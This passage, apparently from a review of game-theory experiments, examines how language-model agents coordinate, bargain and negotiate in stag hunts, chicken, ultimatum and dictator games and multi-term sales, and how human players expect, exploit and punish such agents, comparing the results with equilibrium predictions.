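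Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied anti-coordination in games of 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two of them. Groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models. If each agent had decided at random, using the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, they would have overloaded it in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, or 31% with four agents and two places.

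That random rule protects the resource, but the experiment did not reward agents for protecting it. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or for staying away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise. With three agents and one place, going wins if neither of the others goes, and staying wins if both do. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent goes half the time, which overloads the resource in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, the equilibrium overloads it in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to equilibrium, and only the larger ones clearly went too often. The comparison between smaller and larger models is also rough, because other conditions varied between runs and many agents had personalities such as "optimist" or "contrarian".

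### Stag hunts and messages

Players in a stag hunt can end up with the worse outcome even when all their beliefs are correct, because hunting hare together is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium a population plays matters a great deal in models of preference evolution. In the tests by Cobben and colleagues, copies of the same model reached the better outcome in 57% of stag hunts on average, ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. A player who doubts that its partner will hunt stag should hunt hare, so a low rate need not mean that a model reasoned badly.

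Hunting stag is riskier with more players. Suppose hunting hare always yields 2, and hunting stag yields 4 if all players do it and 0 otherwise. With two players, hunting stag is worthwhile if the partner joins with probability at least one half. With four, the chance that all three others join must be at least one half, so if they choose independently and are equally likely to join, each must join with probability of at least about 79%.

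Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a four-player stag hunt with four different open-weight models in each group. Without communication, no model chose stag. When each could send a single word beforehand, 96.7% of choices were stag. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, the share of stag choices rose from 52.2% without communication to 100% with it. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern as the mixed groups.

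The size of this effect is striking because the messages were not binding. In the two-player stag hunt described earlier, a player who intends to hunt hare earns 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if its partner hunts hare, so it also has a reason to announce "stag". A sceptical payoff-maximiser could therefore ignore the message. The models treated each other's messages as reliable, and this was correct because they also played the actions they had announced.

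Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, examined what happens when messages become unreliable. Groups of copies of a model played stag hunts of up to four rounds. The agents spoke in turn, and each saw what earlier speakers had announced. The software reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the game itself. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the success rate fell from 97% when one agent's choices were reversed to 12% when four agents' choices were.

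Most of that collapse came directly from the software reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses three of those choices, only two stag hunters remain. Judged by the agents' original choices, success fell only from 97% to 78%. Stag was a reasonable first choice, because with these payoffs it is worthwhile if each of the other four agents hunts stag with a probability above about 39%. But the unaffected agents did not adjust enough when the hunts kept failing. With four agents reversed, they averaged 1.44 points, although hare guaranteed 2. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling them to help the group reach the best equilibrium. Liu and colleagues did not test false messages while leaving the agents' real choices intact.

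### When messages do harm

Messages are less reliable when the players' interests conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Cobben and colleagues found that crashes rose from 6% to 26% when they added messages to the prompt, and to 38% when they added contracts. When a model learned that the other driver would swerve, it often went straight. This is a best response to that belief, but the other model had also learned that its opponent would swerve, so both went straight and crashed.

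*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), a follow-up to the FAIRGAME experiments, found that messages consistently helped in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce coordination in the battle of the sexes, which had fewer runs. A message such as "let's go to the same place" doesn't settle which place, and two players who each announce their own favourite are no closer to agreeing.

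Messages can also increase cooperation while lowering earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou tested messages in a ten-round public goods game where players could pay to punish each other. When the group multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens, as agents who had signalled cooperation were exploited and punished. With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose to 100% and earnings rose slightly. At that multiplier, each contributed token became four, split equally among the four players, so contributors got their token back and could no longer gain by withholding it.

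A mediator worked better than messages or contracts. Cobben and colleagues told the models that a trusted third party would privately recommend an action to each player, using a random device that both knew about. Across all games and six models, the share of best joint outcomes rose 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Like a coin toss for a couple choosing between football and ballet, the recommendations give both players matching beliefs, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

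### Newer models

In Cobben and colleagues' tests, successive OpenAI models got better at some kinds of coordination and worse at another. The table shows how often copies of each model reached the best joint outcome.

| | Pure coordination | Battle of the sexes | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 66% | 45% | 72% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 84% | 54% | 55% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 81% | 40% | 31% |

The gain in pure coordination is probably real, and newer models also relied less on the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled that order, average success fell by 10.5 percentage points, but it fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results in the battle of the sexes show no clear trend, since repeated runs for these models typically varied by 6 or 7 points. The decline in the stag hunt is too large to be noise.

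GPT-5.6 Luna, a later model, did very well in the stag hunt and moderately well in the battle of the sexes, but Sinishaw and colleagues had told it that it was playing a copy of itself. That information helps a lot in a stag hunt, because a player that expects its copy to reason as it does can be confident that the copy will also hunt stag. Testing the same model with and without this information would show how much of the improvement comes from the model itself.

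## Ultimatum games and bargaining

When a couple chooses between football and ballet, both partners gain by agreeing, but each prefers a different agreement. Bargaining also mixes shared and opposed interests, but the players can make each other offers. In the ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer, which the responder accepts or rejects.

### A responder who dislikes inequality

Between payoff-maximisers, the proposer offers 1 token out of 100 and the responder accepts it. A responder who dislikes inequality may turn that offer down. Economists often describe such a responder with a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, and Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, fitted it to a language model. For a player who gets x while the other player gets y, it is

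U = x − α · (y − x) if x is less than y, and

U = x − β · (x − y) otherwise.

Here α measures envy and β measures guilt, the two concerns that Lu and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o. Rejection leaves both players with nothing, which has a utility of zero. A responder offered x tokens out of 100 therefore accepts if x − α(100 − 2x) is at least zero, or

x ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α).

The lowest acceptable offer is 25 tokens when α is 0.5 and 34 when α is 1. The responder accepts an offer of half however large α is.

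A proposer who offers x tokens, up to 50, gets a utility of 100(1 − β) − (1 − 2β)x if the responder accepts. When β is below one half, this utility falls as the offer rises, so the proposer offers the least it thinks the responder will accept. When β is above one half, the proposer offers 50 even to a responder who would take less.

A responder's threshold therefore depends only on its preferences, but an offer also depends on the proposer's beliefs. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) makes this point about people, whose equal offers may reflect caution rather than fairness. According to Corazzini and colleagues, typical human estimates are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. People with these values would reject offers below about 27 to 33 tokens, and would offer no more than was needed for acceptance. People actually offer about 40 on average, which suggests that they leave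 a margin because they don't know the responder's threshold.

Corazzini and colleagues estimated an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, a small model from 2024. Neither estimate is convincing. Gemma accepted any positive offer from pools of 2 to 10 units, but a responder with an α of 0.454 would reject an offer of 1 or 2 units out of 10. Accepting 1 out of 10 implies an α of at most 0.125. The estimate of β comes from Gemma's offers, and a selfish proposer who feared rejection might have made the same offers.

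### Are the offers best responses?

Current chatbots offer roughly what people do. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini with stakes from $10 to $10,000, and all five offered between 30% and 47% of the stake. Gu repeated an experiment from *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), in which some models offered more than half. Araujo and Uhlig report that the models' written reasoning gave avoiding rejection as the reason for these offers. If that was the real reason, the models held a false belief about the responder, since even a very envious responder would accept half.

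Whether an offer of 40% is a best response depends on who receives it. *Social preferences or moral concerns* cites an experiment in which 81% of people accepted splits as unequal as 85 to 15. Offering these people 15 of 100 tokens earns the proposer 0.81 × 85, or about 69 tokens on average. Offering more than 31 earns less even if everyone accepts, so most of the chatbots' offers would not have maximised their payoff against these people. Other groups reject low offers more often.

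In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, first as proposers and responders in the same game, and then as responders to a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 tokens. We can therefore compare a model's offers with its own rejections. The table shows six of the models.

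| | Average offer | Offers it rejected as responder |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 22 | None |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 50 | Below about 25 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 40 | Below about 33 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 60 | Below about 33 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 51 | Below about 50 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 22 | Nearly all |

Only Mistral made offers close to those that would maximise its payoff against a copy of itself. Qwen3-14B could have kept about 20 more tokens. Gemma 2 offered 22 tokens to a responder that rejected almost every offer, although accepting always paid more.

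Bin Tareaf then changed the game so that a responder who rejected got 40 tokens. A payoff-maximiser should now reject anything below 40. Only R1-Distill 7B did this reliably, and it was also the only model trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf concludes that it had memorised the point where people typically start to reject, about a third of the total.

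Guilt could also explain Qwen3-32B's choices. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, rejecting puts the responder 40 tokens ahead, which is worth 40 − 40β. With β at 0.2, this is 32, so a responder without envy would reject 30 and accept 33. Guilt doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's choices. It accepted 10 tokens when it could have had 40 by rejecting, which would require a β of at least 0.75. A proposer with that much guilt would offer half, but Qwen3-8B offered 22.

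Fehr and Schmidt's function also fits poorly when agents can pay to punish unfairness. It implies that agents will punish more when the gap is wider and less when punishing costs more. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished sharply as soon as a split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, but hardly more when it reached 20–10. They also responded less to the cost of punishing than people did. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that Qwen3-4B rejected more unfair offers when steered towards sadness or disgust.

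### Several rounds of offers

Most negotiations allow counteroffers, and waiting usually costs something. Suppose a buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ<sub>B</sub> for the buyer and δ<sub>S</sub> for the seller. Let x be the share the buyer keeps when it proposes, and y the share the seller keeps when it proposes. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

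x = 1 − δ<sub>S</sub> · y and y = 1 − δ<sub>B</sub> · x, which gives x = (1 − δ<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>B</sub> · δ<sub>S</sub>).

If δ<sub>S</sub> is 0, the seller gains nothing by waiting, so a buyer who proposes first keeps everything, as in the ultimatum game. If δ<sub>B</sub> is 0.9 and δ<sub>S</sub> is 0.4, that buyer keeps 94%. In this equilibrium, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived in 1982, the more patient player gets more and the other player accepts the first offer.

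Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, added private information. In their game, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and earn nothing if they fail. Both agents' prompts included the payoff formulas, the discount factors and an instruction to reject any contract with a negative profit. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as in Ao and Wu's model.

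The table compares this benchmark with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each bargaining with a copy of itself. "Surplus" is the joint profit as a percentage of the largest possible, before and after subtracting the cost of delay. The last column shows how often a player signed a contract that was worse than no deal.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
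|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| **Flagship models** | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| **Mid-tier models** | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Baseline models** | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| **All models** | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |

The loss-making contracts are clear errors, because the prompt had ruled them out. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models without reasoning ability, account for nearly all of them. Buyers made more of these mistakes than sellers, probably because a buyer's profit is harder to calculate. If demand averages 80 units with a standard deviation of 10, a buyer who orders 80 units will sell about 76 on average and take in about $4,560. A payment of $4,700 looks profitable to a buyer who expects to sell all 80 units for $4,800, but it loses about $140 on average.

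The delays come partly from poor use of the available information. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80. That quantity suits neither type of buyer. In the benchmark, only a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's first offer, and a low-demand buyer reveals its type by making a counteroffer.

Delay can nevertheless benefit one side. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, bargaining took 2.46 rounds and the seller earned $931 on average. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, bargaining took 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. An extra 0.43 rounds reduces the earnings of a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 by only about 4%.

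More patient agents got a larger share, but the effect was weaker than the benchmark predicts. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the benchmark gives the buyer 13% of the surplus, but buyers got 40%. With the factors reversed, they got 71% instead of 91%. Where the benchmark predicts a very unequal split, all nine models reached a more equal one. This is consistent with a dislike of inequality, but also with giving too little weight to the losses from delay.

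The split also depended on the model. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 38% for GPT-5.2, 54% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91% for Qwen3-Max. When different flagship models bargained with each other, Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller and kept only 27% of the surplus, even though it could find efficient contracts.

### Using knowledge of the other side

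In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Random weights determined how much each side cared about each term. In some conditions, the prompt also listed the other side's preferences in order of importance, whereas Liang and Xu's sellers had to infer what their buyers wanted. The table shows average utilities in completed deals, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

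| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. Counting failed negotiations as zero lowers the informed seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31.

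The agents had understood the information. When Cosentino and colleagues extracted beliefs from the models' written reasoning, informed agents' accuracy about the partner's five most important terms exceeded 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. As in the experiments on belief and action described earlier, the agents failed when they acted on their beliefs. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted and got little or nothing in return on the terms that mattered to them.

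The missed opportunity was large because price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility on average. A seller who conceded on the car's model or interior could have asked for a higher price in return. When the two sides preferred different options on such terms, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases, yet the price was nearly the same whichever side conceded.

In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price named and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Psychologists call this pull of an initial number anchoring. An opening price can also carry information about what a player will accept, but if that explained the result, the final price should have reflected the players' preferences more clearly. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also reports strong anchoring in frontier models.

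Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This did not measurably improve informed agents' efficiency, and it raised their rate of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The individual proposals made sense, but the agents did not build on each other's proposals from one turn to the next.

Weaker models make a simpler mistake. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models playing the seller often revealed the lowest price they would accept, although they were told not to. The same paper criticises model buyers for opening at the seller's minimum of $225,000, while people opened near $230,000, the middle of the range in which both sides would gain. But opening at the seller's minimum can be a good choice for a payoff-maximising buyer.

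### Hostile sellers and training on payoff

An opponent can take advantage of an agent that concedes easily. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026), a workshop paper, compared language models' play with computed equilibria in auctions, markets and public goods games. It found that the models conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchoring and pressure from opponents.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the effect of pressure on buyers and then trained one to resist it. Their buyers negotiated over products from Amazon, with a private budget B, against a seller with a private cost C. A deal at price P gives the buyer a reward of

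R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

When the budget exceeds the cost, the buyer's reward for a deal is its share of the surplus. The reward is 0 if there is no deal and −1 if the buyer offers more than its budget. For some products the cost exceeded the budget, so the buyer should have walked away.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on this reward alone, with 802 products and an untrained copy of the model as the seller. The software blocked any offer below the seller's cost. They tested the trained model on 128 other products, with a neutral seller and with sellers prompted to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly every offer. The table gives the average reward.

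| Seller | Qwen3-30B before training | Qwen3-30B after training | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| **Begging** | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| **Insulting** | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| **Unyielding** | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |

Begging barely affected GPT-5.4, so pity cannot be the main reason for its concessions. Insults reduced its reward by more than two thirds. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, because a seller told to be aggressive may also hold out for a higher price. But the trained buyer faced sellers with the same instructions and still got four times as much reward as GPT-5.4.

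Before training, Qwen3-30B tended to treat its budget as a target. In one negotiation with a budget of $56, it opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60 and immediately offered $56, which left it with no surplus. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then bought the product for $30.

During training, the buyer first lowered its opening offers so far that sellers walked away and the share of successful deals dropped. It then raised its opening offers somewhat and reached more deals. Finally, it lowered them again but kept the seller talking for longer, and still closed about 90% of possible deals. Over all of training, its share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and the rate at which it exceeded its budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

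The trained buyer had learned something close to a best response to one particular seller, and part of what it learned carried over to other sellers. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, it reached a deal in 75% of negotiations and got 41% of the surplus in those deals, which is the figure the paper reports. If failed negotiations count as zero, its average share falls to about 31%, and GPT-5.4 as the buyer would average about 17% on the same basis. None of these sellers had itself been trained to bargain, so the results don't show how two trained agents would bargain with each other.

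### People, language models and Bayesian agents

Over-concession is less visible when everyone concedes. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Over nine turns, players proposed trades that either of the others could accept. The study used the same starting positions for 216 people, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024), and a purpose-built Bayesian program.

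The program kept a probability for every combination of values the others might have, and ruled out combinations that their decisions contradicted. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain, meaning the gain multiplied by the chance that somebody would accept. This rule is an explicit best response, although it maximizes only the gain expected from the next trade.

With three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the maximum joint gain and human groups 59%. Across all versions of the game, Bayesian groups achieved 74% to 80% and Gemini groups 42% to 45%. GPT-4o and the human participants got similar totals in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the model readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and often had their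 offers rejected.

Each group contained only one kind of agent, so GPT-4o's generous trades went to copies that were generous in return. A Bayesian agent playing against GPT-4o would probably have taken much more than an equal share. The Bayesian agents also benefited from playing each other, because they assumed that players accept any profitable trade, which was true of all their opponents. That assumption would have been wrong for people who reject trades they consider unfair.

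Qian and colleagues also checked whether players would have had a better option later. One player gained $1.80 by trading nine red chips for nine blue ones, then saw an offer worth $2.00 that it no longer had the red chips to accept. Their analysis counts this as regret, but taking a sure $1.80 can be a best response when the player doesn't know what the next player will offer. Proposing a trade that loses money is harder to reconcile with best responses, and both language models did so more often than people did.

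### Generosity or mistaken concession

An agent that gives away more than it needs to may care about the other side, or it may be bargaining badly. One way to find out is to have it play the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split. According to the figures Bin Tareaf uses, people give about 28% on average in this game and 40% in the ultimatum game, so part of their ultimatum offer seems to be a response to the risk of rejection.

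Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten leading models, and only five offered more when the other player could reject. If a model gives half in both games, its choices may reflect a high guilt parameter (β) in Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. A model that gives, for example, 30% in both is harder to describe as a best responder, because under that function a dictator gives nothing if β is below one half and gives half if β is above it.

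Swapping roles also tests for generosity, since a generous agent should be generous as both buyer and seller. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiments, a model playing the seller accommodated what it believed the buyer wanted, but the same model playing the buyer moved against what it believed the seller wanted. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer took 91% of the surplus and the seller got 9%. A single concern for others cannot produce both behaviors, though a learned idea of how buyers and sellers behave could.

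Tak and colleagues found a pattern that fits generosity better. Qwen3-4B asked for less when selling an object than it said it would pay for the same object, the opposite of what people do, and other reasoning models showed similar tendencies. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught the models to set prices that favour the other side. Someone could exploit this by buying a mug from such an agent for $8, selling it back for $10, and repeating the trade until the agent runs out of money.

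Training on payoff could correct mistakes, change preferences or do both. Qwen3-30B's budget violations were mistakes, since the rules forbade them, so their decline is a correction. Its tougher bargaining could come from fewer mistakes or from changed preferences. GPT-5.4 with reasoning never exceeded its budget and still got only 44% of the surplus in its completed deals with the neutral seller, so avoiding obvious errors is not enough to make an agent bargain hard. Telling the buyer the seller's lowest acceptable price would help separate the two causes. A payoff-maximiser would then offer that price, while an agent that knowingly paid more would be acting out of generosity or a habit of splitting the difference.

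## What opponents learn about an agent and how they use it

Premise 4 of the evolutionary models concerns whether opponents can see an agent's preferences. This visibility can help or hurt the agent, depending on how opponents react. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who recognises that its partner will cooperate will exploit that partner by defecting. If the game repeats, the same player may do better to cooperate, but only if it also recognises that the partner will retaliate. A cooperative disposition therefore benefits the agent when opponents can see both that it will cooperate and that it will stop if they defect.

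People are useful opponents for studying this, because they arrive with expectations about chatbots and can revise them as they play.

### What people expect from a language model

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a beauty contest. Three players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average won £3. Ties split the prize. In equilibrium, everybody chooses zero. The students played first against each other and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

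The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3%, or eleven students, against the models. Six of the eleven said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize, although sharing a fixed £3 does not increase the players' total.

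These expectations were wrong, since both models had chosen 50. But the mistake did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 wins when both opponents choose 50. If the third player chooses zero, for example, the target is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. Premise 3 (beliefs are correct) failed, but zero was still a best response to the models' choices.

The shift may be smaller than it looks. All the students played against people first, so they had more time to think about the game before they played against the models. In the three sessions where students had played other versions before the comparison game, the average fell by only 4.1, which could be due to chance.

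In other settings, people expect less cooperation when AI is involved. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) studied people who could not use AI themselves but knew that others in their group might consult it. They contributed less to a public good and put less effort into a game where the lowest effort determines the group's result. They also expected others to contribute less, while the share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same. This suggests that the drop came mainly from these lower expectations, although participants also felt more socially distant from group members who might use AI.

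### Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway

Some people defect even when they expect a machine to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine pre-ChatGPT experiments in which people cooperated less with AI agents than with other people. According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the nearly 2,000 participants expected the AI agents to cooperate as much as humans, so distrust does not explain the gap.

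Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain. The artificial agents were programs, not language models. People cooperated equally often with programs and with other people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but less often with programs in finitely repeated ones. The researchers also recorded what participants expected their partners to do. People were more likely to defect while expecting cooperation when their partner was a program, even one acting on behalf of another person.

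If people exploit programs but not other people in the last round, they probably have different preferences about the two. For example, they may feel less guilty about exploiting a program. In earlier rounds, they might also expect a program to be slower to retaliate. Either way, an agent can lose points because people recognise it as cooperative.

This complicates premise 4. In the worked example with visible types, conditional cooperators were safe because they recognised selfish agents and defected against them. An agent lacks this protection in a one-shot game if its opponents can read it but it cannot read them.

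However, people do hold machines to standards of fairness. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants, in which people gave up money to punish unfair machines as often as they did to punish unfair humans. People may therefore punish a model that exploits them.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report the shared norm. They rated offers in the dictator game as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, and considered it more appropriate to reject a machine's ultimatum offer than a person's. A model may therefore have to offer more than a person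 would to be accepted as often. Participants rated rejections by a machine as no less appropriate than rejections by a person. This matters for a responder who dislikes inequality, because that dislike benefits them only if proposers take the threat of rejection seriously. But the study measured judgements, and people may act differently when their own money is at stake.

### Learning over repeated games

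*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people play against a recent language model. Each of its 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Most participants knowingly played GPT-5.2, and each game used a new copy with no memory of earlier games. Others played another person.

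The researchers varied when the players could chat. They estimated what share of participants followed each of six strategies, allowing for occasional errors. The table shows these shares and how often participants cooperated.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before first round | GPT-5.2, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
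| **Cooperation** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| **Always defect** | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| **Always cooperate** | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| **Grim trigger** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| **Two other strategies** | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

In games without chat, GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round, and its play resembled tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns an expected 150 points and defecting throughout earns 105, yet about 40% of participants seem to have defected throughout. Where cooperation broke down, the human defected first in 99.6% of those games.

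Those participants may have been too pessimistic. If the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, a selfish person facing these payoffs does better with grim trigger than with constant defection when the chance of a grim-trigger partner is above 27%. Constant defection was therefore a best response only for people who thought GPT-5.2 was quite unlikely to reciprocate. Some may also have misjudged the value of future rounds.

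Without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. GPT-5.2 started each game afresh, so the improvement came from the participants. They may have learned how GPT-5.2 plays, how the game works, or both.

A single conversation had a much larger effect. Before the first round, GPT-5.2 stated some rule for the repeated game in 98% of its conversations, most often tit-for-tat. Participants who had this conversation cooperated 84% of the time. Further conversations added less than one percentage point, perhaps because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first and left little to repair. (The no-chat sessions took place in Birmingham and the chat sessions with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster, but a difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.)

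With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference was borderline significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The pairs of people also played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. The results therefore don't suggest that people cooperate less with a model once they can talk to it, but they don't establish that people cooperate more. The experiment had no pairs of people without chat, so it cannot show whether the 49% was low because the partner was a machine.

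### What peaceful play leaves hidden

In the strategy estimates, people seem to reciprocate with each other but cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the two strategies differ only after somebody has defected. With chat before every round, only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection, compared with 28.5% for pairs of people. Many participants classified as unconditional cooperators might have retaliated if GPT-5.2 had defected against them.

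Opponents also cannot tell a model that would forgive every defection from one that plays tit-for-tat, however many rounds of mutual cooperation they observe. A selfish opponent can find out by defecting once, then cooperating in the next round and checking whether the model defects in that round.

With these payoffs, an opponent that tests a tit-for-tat model loses an expected 17 points. It gains 7 points in the first round, but then has a four in five chance of reaching a second round in which it earns nothing instead of 30. If the model always cooperates, the opponent can also defect from the third round on, and gains an expected 29.4 points overall. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the model always cooperates is above about 37%. Opponents have more reason to test a model known for tolerating exploitation than one they expect to retaliate.

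GPT-5.2 often threatened to retaliate, but its threats were only partly reliable. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants who stated a conditional rule for cooperation nearly always followed it when its condition was met, but carried out threats to punish only half the time. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, but most were GPT-5.2's. With chat before every round, GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats. The 50% figure covers 108 cases in which the partner had defected in the previous round, so at least 94 of them involved threats by GPT-5.2.

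Some of the apparent bluffs may have been honest. A message sent after a defection can mean "if you do that again, I will punish you", and a sender who meant this could cooperate in the next round without contradicting the threat.

The chat worked in this experiment because GPT-5.2 usually cooperated as it had promised. A selfish model could send the same opening message and then defect, but the researchers did not test this. In a repeated game, people can at least compare a partner's words with its actions. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and followed through if their partner consistently did the same, whether the partner was a human or an AI. Participants were also more likely to cooperate with a consistently cooperative AI than with people who did not cooperate.

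### When people know the strategy

People may not play a best response to an agent even when they know its strategy exactly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told people they were playing a computer program that followed grim trigger, and explained the strategy. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, cooperating throughout earned more than defecting throughout if the chance of another round was above one half, and less if it was below.

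In two groups of students and one of online workers, only 1% to 3% of participants played optimally in every round of every game, and 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. Participants did respond to how long the game was likely to last. In one student group, 10% cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 10%, and 76% did when it was 70%. But about a quarter still defected at the start of the longer game, where cooperation was clearly better.

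Between 40% and 54% of participants cooperated at least once after they had defected, although grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection. Others began by cooperating and later defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. Guessing could not raise their expected earnings, since the chance of another round was the same after every round.

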